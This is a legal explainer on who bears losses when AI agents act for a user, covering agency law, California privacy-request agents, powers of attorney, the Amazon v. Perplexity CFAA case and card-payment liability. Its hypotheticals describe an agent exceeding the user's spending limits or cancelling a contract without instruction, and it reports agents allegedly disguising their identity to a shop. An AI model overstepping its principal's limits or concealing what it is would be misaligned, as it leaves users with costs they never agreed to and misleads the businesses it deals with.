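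The result is much less certain if the agent simply telephoned and said it was calling for Ana. Under agency law, its claim proves nothing about its authority. But if the provider can show that the agent was Ana's, the provider can argue that she used a tool and is bound by what the tool did.

Ana's position is strongest if the provider received a signed credential stating her $60 limit. A provider that read the limit and still accepted $75 could not reasonably believe she had agreed. She may also be able to claim mistake under contract law, since the provider had reason to know something had gone wrong.

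That protection gives her a reason to show the provider her limit, even though this weakens her agent's bargaining position. The extra $15 a month comes to $180 over a 12-month contract. Whether or not the provider knew her limit, she should object as soon as she sees the bill, because she could ratify the deal by keeping the plan.

#### The agent cancels the contract

The same reasoning applies to a cancellation, although a cancellation is easier to misunderstand. An agent that says "then we'll have to cancel" may be bargaining. Courts generally ask what a reasonable listener would have understood, so a representative who closes the account because of one such remark is taking a risk.

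If the agent logged in as Ana and pressed the button to close the account, the provider could reasonably take that as her decision. If the agent used a token without permission to close the account, the provider's system should have refused, and Ana could fairly ask the provider to restore her old contract. Restoring it would probably cost the provider little, so many such disputes may never reach a court.

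#### An impostor's agent does either

Ana did not choose or use the impostor's software, so the software's acts aren't hers under section 9. She also said nothing to the provider that would give the software apparent authority. The provider therefore probably bears the loss, and its claim against the impostor is worth little if nobody can find the impostor.

Ana could still lose a dispute because of her own conduct, for example if she learned that someone was posing as her agent and didn't warn the provider. She may also have trouble proving that the agent wasn't hers, especially if it logged in with her password. A hijacked agent is harder to classify because the software is Ana's but the instructions come from someone else.

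Who probably bears the loss in each case depends on what the provider had to go on:

| What happened | Ana's login or a broad token | Only the agent's word | Ana's signed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent accepts $75 or cancels | Ana | Disputed | The provider |
| An impostor's agent does either | The provider, if Ana can show it wasn't hers | The provider | The provider |

When Ana bears the loss, she may have a claim against the company that runs her agent. The company may try to rule out that claim in its terms. Grok Bot's terms, for example, make the user responsible for the call.

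A checked credential would give the provider better evidence that the grant came from Ana and give both sides a record of her limits. A provider that checked the credential and stayed within those limits would have a strong defence if Ana later changed her story. One that accepted the credential without reading the limits would have a weaker defence than if it had never received them.

### California's rules for authorized agents

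California tells businesses how to check a representative in one narrow area, privacy requests. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can use an "authorized agent" to ask a business what data it has about them, have it correct or delete the data, and tell it to stop selling the data. The agent must be a person or a business entity, so Ana's software doesn't qualify by itself, but the company that runs it could.

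The proof a business may demand depends on the request:

| Request | What the business may ask for |
|---|---|
| See, correct or delete data | Proof of Ana's signed permission, and one further step from Ana |
| Stop selling or sharing data | Ana's signed permission |
| Stop selling or sharing data, sent as a browser signal | No proof of permission |

As the further step in the first row, the business can ask Ana either to verify her identity or to confirm directly that she gave permission. The original 2020 rules let a business require both, but a 2021 amendment limited it to one. An electronic signature is enough. A business can't require a formal power of attorney or make Ana pay for a notary.

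The differences depend on how much harm an impostor could do. A false request to stop selling Ana's data does her little harm, but a false request to see it could give a stranger her whole file. Direct confirmation means checking with Ana herself.

Consumer Reports, which has filed such requests as an authorized agent, has objected that extra verification defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Ana might hire an agent to avoid corresponding with 50 companies, then receive 50 emails asking her to confirm. If she misses one, the company that sent it can keep her data. A company that profits from the data has little reason to make its email easy to find or answer.

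Businesses, by contrast, worry about handing personal data to someone with a forged permission, and about companies that send requests in bulk with too little information to identify each customer. A signed form from a stranger is weak evidence if the business has no earlier signature to compare it with.

Both objections would apply to AI agents on a larger scale, because software can send requests at almost no cost. The California rules also cover only privacy requests, so Ana's broadband provider couldn't use them to decide whether to accept a new contract from her agent.

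### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them, often in financial or property matters. In California, it generally must be dated, signed, and either notarized or signed by two witnesses. The person it names must be able to make contracts, so it cannot name software.

A power of attorney can give a third party legal protection that no credential for AI agents can yet provide. In California, a business that relies on a power of attorney in good faith is protected if the person named as agent presents the document, the document appears valid, and it carries the notary's certificate or the witnesses' signatures. The business knows in advance which checks will protect it, even if the document later turns out to be invalid.

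Under California law, the representative can also sign a sworn statement that they don't know of any revocation, and a third party acting in good faith can treat it as conclusive proof that the grant is still in force. A status list gives fresher information, but no comparable statute protects a provider that checked one an hour before Ana revoked the grant.

Wire transfers between businesses are a closer parallel to software. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from an unauthorized payment order. Separate rules cover consumers' electronic transfers, so Ana doesn't bear this risk.

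A power of attorney would be excessive for a broadband bill. Few people would visit a notary to save $10 a month, and a broad power of attorney could give the representative far more authority than Ana intended.

### When a website refuses the agent

So far, the third party has been willing to deal with Ana's agent if it can confirm her permission. Amazon has argued that a user's permission is not enough and that the website must also agree.

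Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. On 31 October, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them (Amazon, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

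*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a useful precedent for Amazon. Users had allowed a company called Power to send messages through their Facebook accounts. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable despite the users' consent. The district court relied on this case on 9 March 2026, when it ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. It found strong evidence that Comet had entered those accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

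The appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. The reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depends on how Comet works:

1. The customer tells the assistant what to buy.
2. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.

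Perplexity argued that its own computers never accessed Amazon's. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, and said that any intent behind the purchase was the customer's. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop by itself. It argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the assistant did because Perplexity's servers directed it.

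The court sided with Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges described the assistant as a tool that the customer used to enter Amazon's computers. They also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, which courts interpret narrowly when its meaning is unclear. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

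The same idea makes Ana responsible for her agent's acceptance of $75. Here it helps the customer, because if the agent's visit counts as the customer's own, the customer's right to use the account covers it.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on agentic AI under the CFAA. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" and read the Ninth Circuit's ruling as agreeing with that criticism.

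The ruling is narrow, though. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. The facts would differ for an agent that runs in its operator's data centre and contacts the shop directly. The judges also didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

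Amazon again asked the court to intervene, and the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. That is the latest public ruling in the case.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers.

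Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Constantin notes that, at launch, Meta said Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

A customer's permission is therefore probably enough to make access by an agent like Comet authorized under the hacking laws, at least in the Ninth Circuit. But that permission doesn't oblige a shop to serve the agent. If Ana's contract with the shop bans agents, using one may put her account at risk, even if the agent does exactly what she asked.

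### Who pays for an unauthorized purchase

Payment law has its own rules on lost money, and they treat a thief very differently from an agent that overspends. An agent overspends if, for example, Ana allows it to spend $120 on a router and it pays $180.

#### Credit cards in the United States

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. According to the official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders online with only the card details. However, a purchase counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

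Under that definition, the rules that applied to Ben apply here too. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent a card to a business associate with instructions to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the $50 limit didn't apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let someone else use the card.

Ana is in a similar position if she gives her agent her card number and tells it not to spend more than $120. Her bank can argue that she authorized the agent to use the card and that her private limit is a matter between her and the agent. If she keeps the $180 router, she has also benefited from the purchase. Her case is stronger if she signed a mandate with a $120 limit and someone in the payment chain failed to enforce it.

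#### Debit cards and bank transfers

The rules for debit cards are stricter. If Ana gives someone her card or login and that person exceeds her instructions, she is fully liable under the official commentary until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. These rules were written for people such as relatives and colleagues, and how they apply to software is unsettled. Ana probably pays whether the agent is treated as a tool she used to make the transfer herself or the company operating it is treated as someone she gave access to.

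If a thief steals a cardholder's card, she loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and up to $500 if she waits longer. There is no fixed limit on her loss from later transfers that she could have prevented by reporting a problem within 60 days of her bank statement.

South and colleagues advise against putting card details in an agent's instructions. They prefer a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces an explicit spending limit, which would block the $180 payment before a dispute arose.

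If Ana gets her money back, her bank and the shop still have to settle who bears the loss. Under card network rules, the shop usually pays for a fraudulent online purchase, but the bank often pays instead if it authenticated the cardholder. This gives shops a reason to want better evidence from agents.

#### The European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If Ana disputes a payment, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used her card correctly is not necessarily enough to prove that she agreed.

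A cardholder can lose up to €50 if someone uses her lost or stolen card, and the full amount if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving an AI agent her security codes was grossly negligent. That argument is stronger if she ignored a clear warning than if she used a service the bank supported.

EU banks must use strong customer authentication for most online payments, checking two independent factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval must be tied to the exact amount and the shop. A customer who approves a $180 payment on her phone will have trouble calling it unauthorized. If the bank didn't require this authentication, she generally owes nothing for an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently.

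An agent that buys while she is asleep can't easily get that approval. She could instead authorize the shop in advance to collect a payment later. If she didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge is more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund.
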